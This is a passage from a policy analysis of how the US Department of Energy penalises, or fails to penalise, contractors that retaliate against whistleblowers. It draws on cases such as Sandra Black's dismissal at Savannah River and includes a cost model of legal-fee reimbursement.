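DOE has proposed at least one fine for retaliation since the rule took effect. In November 2017 it proposed fining Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the company running the Savannah River Site, $320,000 for retaliating in 2015 against an employee who had reported a workplace safety concern. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Savannah River Contractor Fined $320K For Penalizing Worker Who Reported Safety Incident* (2017) described the notice as preliminary. According to Agri-Pulse, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals had already found that the company retaliated and ordered it to compensate and reinstate the employee. DOE did not disclose what the reprisal was.

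The proposed fine was more than three times the total for 2005 and 2008. It was well above the current maximum for a single worker safety violation, so DOE must have counted more than one violation or more than one day. DOE can therefore seek a substantial fine.

But the case did not test the new rule, because DOE based the fine on worker safety requirements. The reprisal also took place before the rule existed, so the company could have objected if DOE had applied the rule.

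In March 2017 the Office of Hearings and Appeals had ruled that the same company illegally fired an employee who had cooperated with a congressionally led investigation into retaliation at the site. Weapons Complex Monitor's *DOE Office Says SRNS Retaliated Against Whistleblower* (2017) dated the firing to 2014, a year before the reprisal in the November notice. The two reports may concern different employees, or one of the dates may be wrong. If the cases are separate, it is unclear whether DOE ever sought a fine for the firing.

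### Retaliation that DOE cannot fine

Many employees with a valid retaliation claim fall outside both sets of rules. Part 708 protects an accountant who reports false timesheets as well as a technician who reports a leak, but DOE can fine the contractor only if the retaliation concerned nuclear or worker safety. One commenter on the 2016 proposal objected to limiting the rule to nuclear safety. DOE correctly answered that Part 851 covers other workplace hazards, but Part 851 does not help someone who reports fraud or waste.

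DOE's power to impose nuclear safety fines for retaliation also depends on Part 708, which may expire. If it does, DOE could still impose the smaller worker safety fines, because Part 851 separately protects workers who report hazards.

Settlements are a larger gap in practice. The 2005, 2008 and 2017 notices all followed rulings by the Office of Hearings and Appeals, and DOE has no such ruling when a contractor settles first. Enforcement officials told GAO that they often had no way of knowing about alleged retaliation once the parties had settled. Many agreements also forbid the employee to discuss the facts. A settlement can also require the employee to withdraw retaliation complaints, as Walter Tamosaitis agreed to do when he settled with URS.

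The 2017 rule may let DOE act in more settled cases than it appears to have done. If an employee settles and a judge dismisses her complaint without deciding it, DOE could argue that the case ended on procedural grounds, though a contractor could dispute this because the rule does not directly address settlements. If she settles before filing a complaint anywhere, DOE only has to wait until the 180 days have passed.

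DOE's enforcement staff could also use evidence from contracting officers. An officer who refuses to reimburse a settlement because the contractor probably retaliated must put that conclusion in writing. The rule does not treat the conclusion as a final decision, but it would be a good reason to open an investigation. The quarterly review that GAO described covers Labor Department complaints and court decisions, but not these written conclusions.

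If DOE fined contractors even when they settled, contractors would have less reason to settle, and employees might wait years for money they could otherwise have had in months. DOE could lessen this problem by sharply cutting fines for contractors that settle promptly and report the case themselves, since it already reduces them for self-reporting and for cooperating with the employee's claim. Currently, a contractor that settles quietly can usually expect no fine, while one that reports its own retaliation has to rely on DOE's leniency.

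## Fee reductions and fear of raising concerns

DOE can also punish a contractor by paying it a smaller fee. At a large site, a fee cut could cost the contractor far more than any fine DOE has proposed for retaliation, and DOE does not need a judge's ruling first. DOE could also cut the fee because employees are afraid to raise concerns, even if none of them has proved a case. GAO found in 2016 that contracting officers at the three sites it visited generally did not penalize contractors for such fear. No fee cut tied to retaliation or to employees' fear of raising concerns has become known since then.

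### How a contractor earns its fee

At sites such as Savannah River, the contractor has to earn its fee each year. A performance evaluation and measurement plan sets the criteria, and officials assess the contractor against them after the year ends, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025).

The Department of Energy's *FY2021 SRNS Fee Determination Scorecard* (2022) shows how the department sets a contractor's fee. Each criterion has a maximum fee. Officials rate the contractor's work in words, convert the rating to a percentage and pay that share of the maximum. Part of the fee depends on objective results and part on officials' judgement. The part based on judgement includes a criterion for overall performance. A senior official makes the final decision. For example, the associate principal deputy administrator of the National Nuclear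 Security Administration, the department's weapons agency, signed its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2025 Award Fee Determination* (2025).

Suppose a plan sets aside $5 million for management and safety, and DOE would normally award 90 percent of it. If officials lower the score to 60 percent because employees are afraid to report hazards, the contractor loses $1.5 million. Officials do not have to prove that anyone broke the law, as long as the criterion covers how the contractor treats its staff. But a single score can cover many kinds of work, so good results in other areas can hide a penalty for retaliation or cancel it out.

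Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, the company that runs the site, earned $39.2 million of a possible $44.9 million for fiscal year 2016, or 87 percent, according to Weapons Complex Monitor's *SRNS Receives $39M of Possible $44.9M Award Fee*. Each percentage point was therefore worth about $449,000.

### Fee that depends on safety

DOE can cut the fee again after it has scored the year's work. A standard clause in its management and operating contracts, *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), makes the fee depend on the contractor meeting the contract's requirements for safety, health, the environment and classified information. If the contractor doesn't, the contracting officer can reduce the fee without the contractor's consent.

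The size of the cut depends on how serious the failure is. The table shows the percentages applied to the hypothetical laboratory's $3 million fee and to the $39.2 million that Savannah River's contractor earned in 2016.

| Degree of failure | Safety examples | Cut | $3 million fee | $39.2 million fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A failure that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker | 26–100% | $780,000 to $3 million | $10.2 million to $39.2 million |
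| Second | Not complying with the approved safety management system | 11–26% | $330,000 to $780,000 | $4.3 million to $10.2 million |
| Third | Not correcting problems that inspectors have documented | Up to 11% | Up to $330,000 | Up to $4.3 million |

The clause does not mention retaliation. It would most likely apply to retaliation through the safety management system, the contractor's DOE-approved plan for building safety into its work. DOE's policy on these systems calls for a workplace free of retribution. If a contractor's approved plan includes that commitment, dismissing a technician for reporting a leak could be a second-degree failure. The contractor could argue that one manager's decision was not a failure of the whole system, and the clause gives the officer little guidance for choosing between the two readings.

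The officer must also consider mitigating factors, such as how much control the contractor had over the event, whether it found the problem itself, and its general safety record. A contractor with few accidents could therefore argue for a smaller cut. The clause probably would not apply to the dismissal of an accountant for reporting fraud, because it covers only safety, health, the environment and classified information.

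The clause has one advantage over fines, which is its timing. Under DOE's 2017 rule on nuclear safety fines, the department must wait until the employee's own case is over. Under the fee clause, DOE makes the cut as soon as practicable after the year ends, or after it learns of the failure if that is later. It could therefore reduce the fee for a past year after a judge finds retaliation.

A contracting officer needs the agreement of the senior DOE official responsible for the programme before cutting the fee, according to FindLaw's *Fee policy* (2025). The officer needs the same agreement before deciding not to cut the fee for a failure that qualifies. That should make it harder to overlook a failure quietly, but the requirement has no effect if the officer never treats the retaliation as a failure.

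### A fee cut compared with a legal bill

In the earlier example, the laboratory spends $600,000 on lawyers in a Part 708 case and loses. DOE can repay at most the $300,000 spent before the final decision, so the laboratory pays at least $300,000 itself. The smallest second-degree fee cut, $330,000, would more than double that minimum loss, to $630,000. If the laboratory instead accepted the decision and stopped spending, DOE could repay all its legal costs, and the fee cut might be its only substantial cost.

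The difference is much larger at Savannah River. A $600,000 legal bill would have been 1.5 percent of the contractor's 2016 fee. The smallest second-degree cut would have been $4.3 million, which is more than the $4.1 million URS paid to settle with Walter Tamosaitis and more than 13 times the $320,000 fine DOE proposed against the Savannah River contractor in 2017.

An officer might reasonably think $4.3 million is too much for one manager's retaliation. The officer could instead classify the failure as third-degree, which has no minimum reduction, or lower the contractor's annual score by a point or two. Losing even one point would have cost the contractor about as much as a typical dispute in these examples, so DOE can impose a proportionate penalty without writing a new rule.

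### Why a chilled work environment is hard to prove

A chilled work environment is one in which employees are afraid to raise concerns. Even a single act of retaliation is hard to prove, but the events to establish are clear. An employee made a disclosure, the employer knew about it, and the employer then took action against her. A judge can examine the dates, the personnel file and the employer's reasons.

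A chilled environment may leave no such record. An engineer who keeps quiet about a faulty valve does not file a complaint, and a colleague who could explain his silence may be afraid to give her name. Officials also cannot judge the environment by the number of complaints alone, which can fall because the site has become safer or because employees are more frightened. More complaints to DOE may mean that employees trust DOE more or that they have stopped trusting the contractor.

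In 2016, DOE's policy was to hold contractors accountable for maintaining an environment free of retribution. Contracting officials told GAO that they could do so if they had sufficient evidence of a chilled environment, but neither the policy nor its guidance specified what evidence would be sufficient. Every manager of a DOE employee concerns programme whom GAO asked about this knew of contractors that had created chilled environments. These managers had no authority to penalise anyone, and at the three sites the contracting officers, who did have that authority, generally passed concerns back to the contractor.

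### Three sites, three responses

At one site, the contracting officer told GAO that he had seen no evidence of a chilled environment, but a contractor official there said he had seen evidence of one in certain pockets of the organisation.

In October 2015 a construction subcontractor at that site told DOE's concerns programme that the main contractor was pressing for unrealistic milestones and putting schedule before safety. A federal safety investigator upheld the concern and recommended changes in a letter to the main contractor. The subcontractor lost its contract the day after the letter arrived. Its representative said he had heard from the firm that hired him that the main contractor wanted the company off the project and permanently barred from the site.

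The timing is strong circumstantial evidence, but GAO did not report the main contractor's explanation or any finding of retaliation. The subcontractor would also have had difficulty bringing a case, because Part 708 protects employees and the apparent target was a company.

At a second site, the contracting officer said that DOE manages the contractor, not its employees, so it relies on the contractor to deal with retaliation until there is a lawsuit. GAO pointed out that this contradicts DOE policy. One contractor there used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of an employee's dealings with DOE's concerns programme, then warned its staff at an all-hands meeting not to take concerns to DOE.

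Officials told GAO that concerns from that contractor's employees dropped substantially afterwards. The manager of DOE's programme asked the department's lawyers at the site for help and got none. He later contacted GAO for advice about a concern involving nuclear quality assurance, because he feared that telling the DOE site manager would expose the employee. He said of his own programme, "if I had a concern, I would not use it."

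At the third site, concerns from one contractor's employees increased significantly after the contractor dismissed the manager of its own concerns programme. DOE's concerns manager wrote a report on the increase. Employees had told him they no longer trusted the contractor's programme, and one asked, "what do you think they will do to me?" DOE notified the contractor and continued to monitor the problem.

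Complaints to DOE therefore fell at the second site and rose at the third, and officials had good reason to attribute both changes to fear. A rule that treated only a drop in complaints as a warning would have missed the third site.

One contractor sent an outside lawyer to every interview with GAO's auditors, including the one with its concerns manager. He told his client not to answer some questions and answered others himself. The auditors thought this also created a chilled environment, although the lawyer could have been protecting the company in a lawsuit.

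### The dismissal of Sandra Black

The concerns manager at the third site was Sandra Black, who had worked at Savannah River since 1980. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Retaliation Complaint pursuant to Title 41 United States Code Section 4712* (2017) sets out the sequence, which neither side disputed:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2014 | Savannah River Nuclear Solutions gives Black a $2,500 award for work beyond her normal level |
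| 27 October | Black tells GAO that managers interfere in her cases, then tells her supervisor what she said |
| 17 November | Her supervisor says the company is moving her to a newly created job |
| First week of December | The company's president says Black will keep her job and report directly to her |
| 8 December | Human resources completes the dismissal papers on the president's instructions |
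| 7 January 2015 | The company dismisses Black for "unsatisfactory job performance" |

On 16 December, eight days after preparing her dismissal, the company sent an email announcing that Black would now report to the president.

Black had described four cases to GAO. In one, she said, the company's deputy general counsel pressed her to change a finding that favoured an employee who had complained about a subcontractor servicing gloveboxes, sealed boxes for handling hazardous material. In another, a vice president wrote a rebuttal that named employees who had said they feared retaliation. She also said an executive called the person who reported badly stored chemicals a "rat", and that the deputy general counsel pushed her to close a case about unpaid lunch breaks. These were her allegations, but a GAO analyst confirmed to the Inspector General that Black had complained of being "bullied"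 and "pressured" by managers.

The company's managers said Black was slow to close cases, had strained relations with colleagues and showed disrespect by making senior managers sign confidentiality agreements before she named employees who had raised concerns. The president also said Black was belligerent when they discussed the transfer. But the company produced no written record of any of this. Black's last appraisal rated her "Meets and Frequently Exceeds", and the dismissal notice did not mention misconduct.

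The president said she had considered whether dismissing the head of the concerns programme might discourage employees from using it. She decided the programme would be "more effective" without Black.

The Inspector General found no direct evidence of a retaliatory motive, but the six weeks between the GAO interview and the dismissal papers, together with Black's good record, were enough to show that the interview contributed to her dismissal. The company's undocumented criticisms did not prove that it would have dismissed her anyway.

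Black nearly had no remedy from DOE. She made a Part 708 complaint on the last day allowed and later complained to the Labor Department. DOE dismissed the Part 708 complaint because both complaints concerned the same firing, and its Office of Hearings and Appeals rejected her appeal on 31 December 2015 (*In the Matter of Sandra Black*, 2015). She could still use section 4712 because DOE had added the necessary clause to the company's contract in October 2014, the month she spoke to GAO.

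In early 2017 DOE ordered the company to rehire Black and pay her nearly $372,000 in back pay, benefits and damages, according to the Associated Press (2017). The company said she would return on 1 April to run the concerns programme again, but it continued to deny retaliation. GAO had reported that Black also alleged retaliation in court, but it is unclear how that lawsuit ended. Because DOE ordered a remedy under section 4712, the cost rules should have barred the company from charging the government for its defence in the DOE proceeding.

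The $320,000 fine that DOE proposed in November 2017 was probably for the same dismissal, since it involved the same company, retaliation in 2015 and an earlier order to reinstate and compensate the employee. According to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor, DOE called the violation "particularly egregious" because senior managers were involved. If Black was the employee, her award and the fine totaled about $692,000, less than 2 percent of the fee the company earned in fiscal year 2016.

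### Surveys that could not measure fear

DOE had tried to find out how widespread the fear was. After the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board criticised the Hanford waste treatment plant in 2011, DOE sent independent reviewers to five other sites and had officials and contractors at 12 sites assess themselves.

GAO considered the independent reviews sound. Outside experts ran the surveys, and between 62 and 92 percent of employees responded. At four of the five sites, only 60 to 70 percent of contractor employees agreed that management did not tolerate retaliation for raising concerns. At the fifth, Los Alamos, 65 to 78 percent agreed, depending on the contractor. Some of those who did not agree may have been unsure rather than expecting punishment.

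The self-assessments were much weaker. DOE reviewers reported in February 2014 that people with little survey experience had written many of the questionnaires. Some questions were leading, and others asked about two things at once. Some employees took the survey on computers whose sign-on screen warned that their activity might be monitored. One organisation thought a 25 percent response rate was good. Several reports left employees' fears of retaliation out of their summaries, the part senior managers were most likely to read.

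Other surveys at Hanford and Savannah River had response rates as low as 19 percent and about 5 percent. The 19 percent rate was at Savannah River, where 18 of 97 employees replied. Responses to that survey dropped within hours, after someone asked whether the electronic folder holding the completed forms would protect employees' anonymity.

A low response rate matters more here than in most surveys because frightened employees may be the least likely to answer. If 50 of a site's 1,000 employees respond and 45 of them feel free to speak, the headline result is 90 percent, but the true figure is 4.5 percent if everyone else is afraid. If 800 respond and 520 feel free to speak, the headline result is only 65 percent, but the survey is far more informative because the true figure must lie between 52 and 72 percent.

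DOE abandoned its first attempt at a 2012 Hanford survey because someone could have linked the answers to names. An employee who helped design the survey heard that managers were pressing staff for favourable answers in the second attempt. The consultant then destroyed the written comments, possibly to protect anonymity, leaving DOE with a summary that officials found of little use.

Survey results were hard to interpret even when the response rate was good. At the Hanford waste treatment plant, the contractor drew positive conclusions when 63 to 74 percent of employees said they could raise concerns without fear. When DOE's independent reviewers asked a similar question there in 2014, 72 to 80 percent answered favorably, but the reviewers marked the subject as needing attention. The following year they accidentally reversed the wording of the question, which made the two years hard to compare.

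In May 2014 DOE published a summary of the exercise. It mentioned that the self-assessments varied in quality but omitted the warning from DOE's reviewers against drawing firm conclusions from them. DOE then planned to keep relying on contractors to assess themselves, with voluntary guidance. A contractor whose fee could be reduced after a bad result has a reason to prefer questions likely to produce favorable answers, although DOE's reviewers attributed some of the flaws in the self-assessments to inexperience and weak guidance from headquarters.

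### What DOE has changed

DOE revised its safety management policy, Policy 450.4A, in January 2018. Under the revised policy, employees should "feel free to raise safety concerns without fear of retaliation", and DOE will hold contractors accountable through regulations, contract clauses and other enforcement tools. GAO accepted the revision as carrying out its recommendation, but noted that the policy defines the steps "broadly" and relies on practices DOE already had. GAO had also asked DOE to clarify what counts as evidence of a chilled environment, but it mentions no such definition in its account of the revision. A contracting officer who wants to cut a fee would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

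DOE changed its employee concerns programmes in January 2019 with a new order, 442.1B. GAO had found that some contractors ran their programmes from the human resources department or the general counsel's office, which also defend the company against retaliation claims. One DOE concerns manager had formally transferred 14 percent of the concerns he received and referred another 26 percent, sometimes back to the contractor. The new order sets out when DOE can pass a concern to the contractor and how it must notify the employee. Contractors report on their programmes every six months, and DOE staff use a checklist to confirm that each programme is separate from management, human resources and the lawyers. DOE still does not tell contractors where in the company to put their programmes.

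GAO's recommendation on independent evaluation, which asked for a consistent method that protects anonymity, remains open and only partly addressed. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments, which is independent of the officials who manage the sites, carried out 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal year 2025. It also finished a multi-year review of the surveys that sites use. Earlier reviews had found significant weaknesses in how sites designed and analysed them. The office planned to publish the lessons in 2026, and GAO thought that might be enough to close the recommendation. Better questionnaires would help, but a contractor that runs its own survey still has to persuade frightened employees that their answers are anonymous.

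### Fees since 2016

Savannah River Nuclear Solutions has continued to earn most of its available fee. According to Weapons Complex Monitor, it received 96 percent for the last ten months of fiscal year 2021 and nearly 95 percent, almost $37 million, for 2022. ExchangeMonitor's *DOE scorecard lauds SRNS role in transition; lab contractor wins high marks* (2024) reported that it earned 95 percent again for 2024. These scores mostly reflect work unrelated to retaliation, and DOE may have had no retaliation to punish in those years.

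The score for fiscal year 2015, when the company dismissed Black, was lower, at 82 percent. DOE did not uphold her complaint until 2017, so its ruling could not have affected that score. Under the current clause, a contracting officer who learned of a safety-related failure that late could still reduce the earlier year's fee. There is no public sign that DOE did this in Black's case.

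## The department as customer, regulator, judge and payer

In Sandra Black's case, DOE bought her employer's services, regulated safety at the site, ruled on her complaint, and decided which of the company's legal bills the government would cover. Different officials do these jobs, but they work for one department, and doing one job well can make another harder.

As a customer, DOE wants the work to stay on schedule, so it has reason to avoid a dispute with a contractor it would struggle to replace. As a regulator, it should be willing to have that dispute. As a judge, it should favour neither side, but its lawyers follow the contractor's defence closely because DOE may have to pay the legal costs.

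DOE sometimes has a financial reason to rule for the employee, because federal law stops it paying for the contractor's further legal work after a final Part 708 ruling in the employee's favour. The subject of the complaint may influence DOE more than money does, since an employee who reports a hazard at a DOE site may be reporting something that DOE's own officials missed or accepted. At the Hanford waste treatment plant, the safety board thought DOE had probably contributed to the chilled atmosphere. An engineer there who brought a Part 708 complaint would have been asking DOE to judge a dispute that could affect its own reputation.

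### What DOE and its contractors share

Legal privilege normally lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential, but the company can lose it by showing the advice to outsiders. DOE requires its contractors to submit draft court filings, requests to settle and budgets for their legal defence, all of which can reveal what their lawyers think of a case.

Under section 719.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a contractor can send DOE privileged papers without losing the privilege, because DOE and its contractors "typically share common legal and strategic interests" in lawsuits. The shared interest comes mainly from DOE's repayment of legal costs, but the section also mentions completing the department's mission and running its sites safely and efficiently.

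Suppose a laboratory dismisses a technician who reported a faulty alarm, and its outside lawyers think she will probably win her Part 708 case. Their agreement with the laboratory must include an initial assessment of the case, and DOE's lawyers can read the assessment. The technician cannot, because the administrative judge can order the laboratory to hand over only unprivileged material. The judge also works for DOE but will not see the assessment unless the laboratory chooses to disclose it.

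Under Part 719, a contractor must conduct its defence as DOE's lawyers direct, including in proceedings before an administrative agency, which appears to cover a Part 708 hearing. If DOE may end up repaying the costs, the contractor must also let the department's representatives work with its lawyers and, if DOE requires it, take over or settle the case. DOE's lawyers can therefore help run a defence before DOE's own hearings office. They could also help an employee by settling a case that the contractor wants to fight.

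The protection for shared papers lasts only while DOE and the contractor have a common interest in the outcome. If DOE's lawyers decided that the contractor had retaliated, the contractor could argue that the common interest had ended and stop sending them privileged papers. DOE's lawyers therefore have a practical reason to stay on the contractor's side until the case is over.

### David Lappa's lawsuit

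The idea that DOE and its contractors share interests predates the regulation. In 1988 Energy Secretary John Herrington opposed fines for contractors, calling their interests and the department's "largely inseparable". Representative Diana DeGette quoted him at a May 2000 hearing, which the House Committee on Commerce published as *Whistleblowers at Department of Energy Facilities* (2000).

The cases at the hearing included that of David Lappa, a nuclear engineer at Lawrence Livermore. Most of the details come from the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower group that represented him. In 1997 workers in the laboratory's plutonium facility put too much plutonium into gloveboxes, risking an uncontrolled nuclear reaction. Lappa served on the committee that investigated and refused to sign a report that left out evidence of deliberate violations.

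Labor Department investigators found that the University of California, which ran the laboratory, had retaliated against Lappa. They ordered it to pay $32,500 for counselling and legal fees. The university did not appeal, but Lappa said the harassment continued, and he sued the university in state court.

DOE had cited the university for the safety violations as its regulator, but it was also reimbursing the university's legal costs. Those costs included more than $300,000 for outside lawyers, according to Representative Richard Burr, who chaired the hearing. DOE also refused Lappa's requests for documents and for interviews with its staff, claiming a joint defence with the university. Lappa had to sue DOE separately, and that month a federal judge called DOE's refusal to let him question its staff "arbitrary and capricious".

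The group also complained that DOE had waived $153,000 in safety fines. DOE probably did so because the 1988 law exempted the university from nuclear safety fines at Livermore, not as a favour.

DOE's general counsel, Mary Anne Sullivan, told the committee in April 2000 that any review of whether Livermore had retaliated "should await the outcome of the proceeding". Meanwhile, DOE was paying for Livermore's side of that proceeding. The 2017 rule on nuclear safety fines now requires a similar wait.

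Burr also read out emails in which DOE's enforcement director disagreed with the general counsel over her view that the department could not take enforcement action over retaliation at a laboratory. The director deferred to the general counsel but proposed sending a letter of concern, which Burr understood DOE never sent.

DOE did not always know what it was paying for. It had assured the subcommittee that it had not reimbursed a contractor's legal fees in a whistleblower case at Rocky Flats, a former weapons plant in Colorado. The afternoon before the hearing, it admitted that the contractor had been billing the department for those fees all along.

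These cases are more than 25 years old, and DOE's critics supplied much of the evidence. Congress and DOE have since tightened the rules on payment, but section 719.8 now gives contractors a firmer basis for claiming a common interest with DOE than they had in 2000.

### The review of Donna Busche's dismissal

Donna Busche managed safety for URS at the Hanford waste treatment plant until the company dismissed her on 18 February 2014. She said it was retaliation for raising safety concerns. The Associated Press (2014) reported that DOE officials told a Senate committee they had neither been asked to approve the dismissal nor approved it. The Inspector General began a review in March but reached no conclusion, because URS and Bechtel, the company URS worked for, withheld documents that their contracts required them to produce even if privileged.

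By 9 April the Inspector General, Gregory Friedman, had warned the Secretary that the companies' law firms were slow to schedule interviews, according to a news digest by the Society of Environmental Journalists.

The companies then withheld 4,540 documents. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Issues Pertaining to the Termination of Ms. Donna Busche* (2014) gives the breakdown:

| Reason for withholding | Bechtel | URS |
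|---|---|---|
| Legal privilege | 235 | 1,551 |
| URS judged them irrelevant | – | 2,754 |
| Total | 235 | 4,305 |

Privilege therefore accounts for only about two-fifths of the withheld documents. URS withheld the rest based on its own judgement of what the investigators needed, though its lawyer eventually agreed to release some of them.

The companies' lawyers argued that giving privileged documents to the Inspector General would waive the privilege in future litigation. They also argued that the contract clauses were too broad to enforce when litigation was under way or likely. If so, the clauses would be unenforceable in most serious retaliation cases, since a dismissed employee who alleges retaliation is likely to sue.

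Section 719.8 could not easily have solved the problem. It protects documents that contractors send DOE to comply with Part 719, such as budgets and draft filings, but only where the contractor and DOE share an interest in the outcome. The Inspector General was investigating whether URS had broken the law, so he and URS did not share one. A contractor can therefore show its legal strategy to the DOE lawyers helping with its defence and still withhold evidence from the DOE investigators examining its conduct.

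DOE told the Northwest News Network (2014) that it had promptly produced all the requested information it had. Friedman mentioned "efforts by senior Department officials" to get the contractors' documents, but did not mention any penalty for withholding them. By July 2014 DOE had reimbursed some of the contractors' legal costs in Busche's case, so it was helping to fund their side of the dispute while its own investigators could not get the contractors' documents.

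### The award to Lawrence Cornett

Cornett's case shows that a ruling against a contractor can be worth little. He worked for Maria Elena Toraño Associates, which was revising a DOE study of the environmental effects of the department's waste programme. He warned that the study's methods would mislead the public about the health risks of waste disposal. The company dismissed him in March 1994.

DOE's hearings office found in December 1996 that this was retaliation. In April 1997 it set the award in the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *Supplemental Order* (1997):

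| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Back pay | $161,864 |
| Interest to June 1997 | $33,543 |
| Lawyers' fees | $76,230 |
| Other costs | $8,963 |
| Total | $280,600 |

Interest continued to build up until payment, which probably explains why later accounts put the award at $300,000.

The company asked the department's leadership to overturn the decision, arguing in part that DOE had given it "direct and explicit orders" to cut staff. DOE therefore had to judge a defence based on its own instructions as a customer. Deputy Secretary Elizabeth Moler rejected the argument in March 1998 in *C. Lawrence Cornett v. Maria Elena Toraño Associates, Inc.*, writing that there was no evidence that DOE had ordered a retaliatory dismissal.

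Cornett had won his case four years after his dismissal. But according to the Government Accountability Project, which also represented him, the company no longer worked for DOE and refused to pay. In 1998 a federal court dismissed his suit to make DOE enforce the award. The group said that bad publicity and the threat of action by Congress eventually led DOE to pay his damages itself, so taxpayers paid for retaliation that DOE had ruled unlawful.

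DOE's 2019 rewrite of Part 708 did not give employees a way to enforce an award. Under the eCFR text, a DOE official carries out a final decision by forwarding it to the contractor. If the contracting officer penalises a contractor for ignoring the decision, the contractor can contest the penalty through the contract's disputes procedure, but the employee has no procedure for contesting the officer's failure to act. The threat of disallowed costs or termination would not have worked on Cornett's employer either, because it no longer had a DOE contract.

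Section 4712 offers employees a better way out because they can generally sue the contractor directly if the agency does not act in time. They may not be able to force the agency to act under that section either. HRD's *Court tosses bid to force EPA whistleblower report against federal contractor* describes a judge refusing to order the Environmental Protection Agency's Inspector General to issue an overdue report. The employee in that case had also lost the chance to sue the contractor because he could have raised the retaliation claim in an earlier discrimination lawsuit and did not.

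### How commercial nuclear plants differ

At a commercial nuclear plant, no single body holds all four roles:

| Role | DOE site | Commercial plant |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | DOE | Buyers of electricity |
| Main safety regulator | DOE | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
| Judge of the employee's complaint | DOE, the Labor Department or a court | Labor Department or a court |
| Payer of the employer's lawyers | Usually DOE | The company |

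The NRC regulates outside companies and does not pay their lawyers, so it has less to lose by criticising them. It tracks retaliation claims whether or not they are proved, so it can see a pattern even if five employees at one plant allege retaliation in a year and all of them settle. DOE's nearest equivalent is its quarterly review of Labor Department complaints.

The NRC also publishes letters to companies about workplaces where employees fear raising safety concerns, which puts pressure on them before anyone has proved a case. At DOE, the contractor may get only a lower fee score, and the public may never learn why.

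Tom Carpenter of the Government Accountability Project told the 2000 hearing that the NRC could suspend or revoke a company's licence if its workers were afraid to raise safety concerns. He urged Congress to let the NRC and OSHA regulate DOE's sites. That would give the sites an independent regulator, but DOE would still reimburse contractors' legal costs and share their privileged papers. Having another agency judge the case doesn't end DOE's support for the contractor either. Lappa won his case at the Labor Department, but DOE still paid the university's legal costs and resisted his requests for evidence.

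### DOE's defence

DOE's strongest argument for keeping shared defence plans privileged is that it repays most of its contractors' legal bills, so it needs to know what the lawyers are doing. If showing DOE a plan waived privilege, DOE would have to either pay without reviewing the plan or let the contractor's opponents see it. The argument applies to every kind of lawsuit, and whistleblowers bring only a small share of them.

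DOE also has a legitimate interest in its mission, and some complaints are unfounded. Sullivan told the 2000 hearing that DOE's policy of "zero tolerance" for retaliation did not require it to accept every claim without letting the contractor respond or appeal. Representative Ed Bryant agreed, although he criticised DOE's payments to contractors. But DOE's interest in safe operation does not always favour the contractor, because DOE should want an employee who is right about a hazard to win.

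The Department of Energy promises "independent fact-finding and a hearing" in *Whistleblower Hearings and Appeals*. To protect that independence, Part 708 bars the judge from discussing a complaint's merits privately with either party once the complaint reaches the hearings office. The investigator takes no further part after finishing the investigation, and the judge does not have to accept the investigator's findings. The Secretary can reverse the office's appeal decision only in extraordinary circumstances. The office has also ruled against large contractors, including Bechtel and Savannah River Nuclear Solutions.

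The ban on private discussions applies to the parties, and DOE is not normally a party. The ban therefore does not expressly stop a judge from discussing a case with the DOE lawyers overseeing the contractor's defence. There is no evidence that judges do this, but DOE could easily extend the ban to those lawyers.

A more serious weakness arises before the case reaches the hearings office. The head of the DOE field office that receives an employee's complaint can dismiss it as "without merit on its face" or because the contractor has offered an equivalent remedy. That official also manages DOE's work at the site, so the contractor's customer reviews the complaint first. After a dismissal, the employee has ten days to appeal to the hearings office. DOE could let employees file directly with the hearings office without affecting DOE lawyers' control over legal bills.

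## Does reimbursement weaken the incentive not to retaliate?

Reimbursement probably weakens the incentive, but nobody has measured by how much. If DOE repays a contractor's legal costs whether or not the contractor retaliated, those costs give the contractor no reason to avoid retaliating. The size of the effect depends on what contractors expect DOE to repay, how often DOE punishes them in other ways, and whether the managers who retaliate think about cost.

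### The argument and its arithmetic

Members of Congress and watchdog groups have made versions of the same argument for more than 25 years. It has four steps:

1. A contractor expects DOE to repay the cost of defending a retaliation case.
2. It does not expect a fine or a fee cut.
3. The employee bears more of the cost of a long case than the contractor does.
4. Retaliation is therefore cheap for the contractor, and employees who see it happen keep their concerns to themselves.

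Representative Tom Bliley, who chaired the House Committee on Commerce, told its May 2000 hearing that a contractor with DOE on its side, "financially and otherwise", is encouraged to keep retaliating. POGO argued in 2016 that weak checks on reimbursement may encourage contractors to fight "endless, and baseless, legal battles". Only Bliley's claim concerns the decision to retaliate. POGO's is about the lawsuit that follows, which reimbursement could easily prolong without having influenced the original dismissal.

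People take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will cover it, a problem economists call moral hazard. Insurers limit it by making the customer pay part of each claim and by raising the premium after a bad year. DOE does neither when it repays a contractor's full cost of defending a Part 708 complaint.

Once an employee has brought a case, the contractor's expected cost is roughly:

> legal costs that DOE does not repay + (chance of a fine × its size) + (chance of a fee cut × its size) + reputational loss

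Legal costs here include any payment to the employee, since DOE can reimburse that too. Suppose the hypothetical laboratory with a $3 million fee dismisses an engineer for reporting a hazard, spends $300,000 on lawyers and pays him $300,000 to settle. The other numbers in the table are also invented, but the fee cut is the smallest that DOE's fee clause allows this laboratory for a second-degree failure.

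| | DOE repays everything | DOE refuses half the time | DOE repays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreimbursed legal costs | $0 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| 2% chance of a $100,000 fine | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 1% chance of a $330,000 fee cut | $3,300 | $3,300 | $3,300 |
| Reputational loss | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected cost of a case | $25,300 | $325,300 | $625,300 |
| Expected cost of retaliating, if one employee in five brings a case | About $5,000 | About $65,000 | About $125,000 |

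Suppose silencing the engineer is worth $100,000 to the laboratory because it helps meet a deadline that part of its fee depends on. Retaliation is profitable if DOE repays everything or refuses repayment half the time, but not if DOE repays nothing.

The result depends heavily on how many employees complain. If only one in ten brings a case, the contractor's expected cost without reimbursement falls to about $63,000, and retaliation is profitable whether or not DOE reimburses the contractor. Refusing reimbursement therefore deters retaliation only if employees can realistically bring a case.

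### What contractors expect DOE to repay

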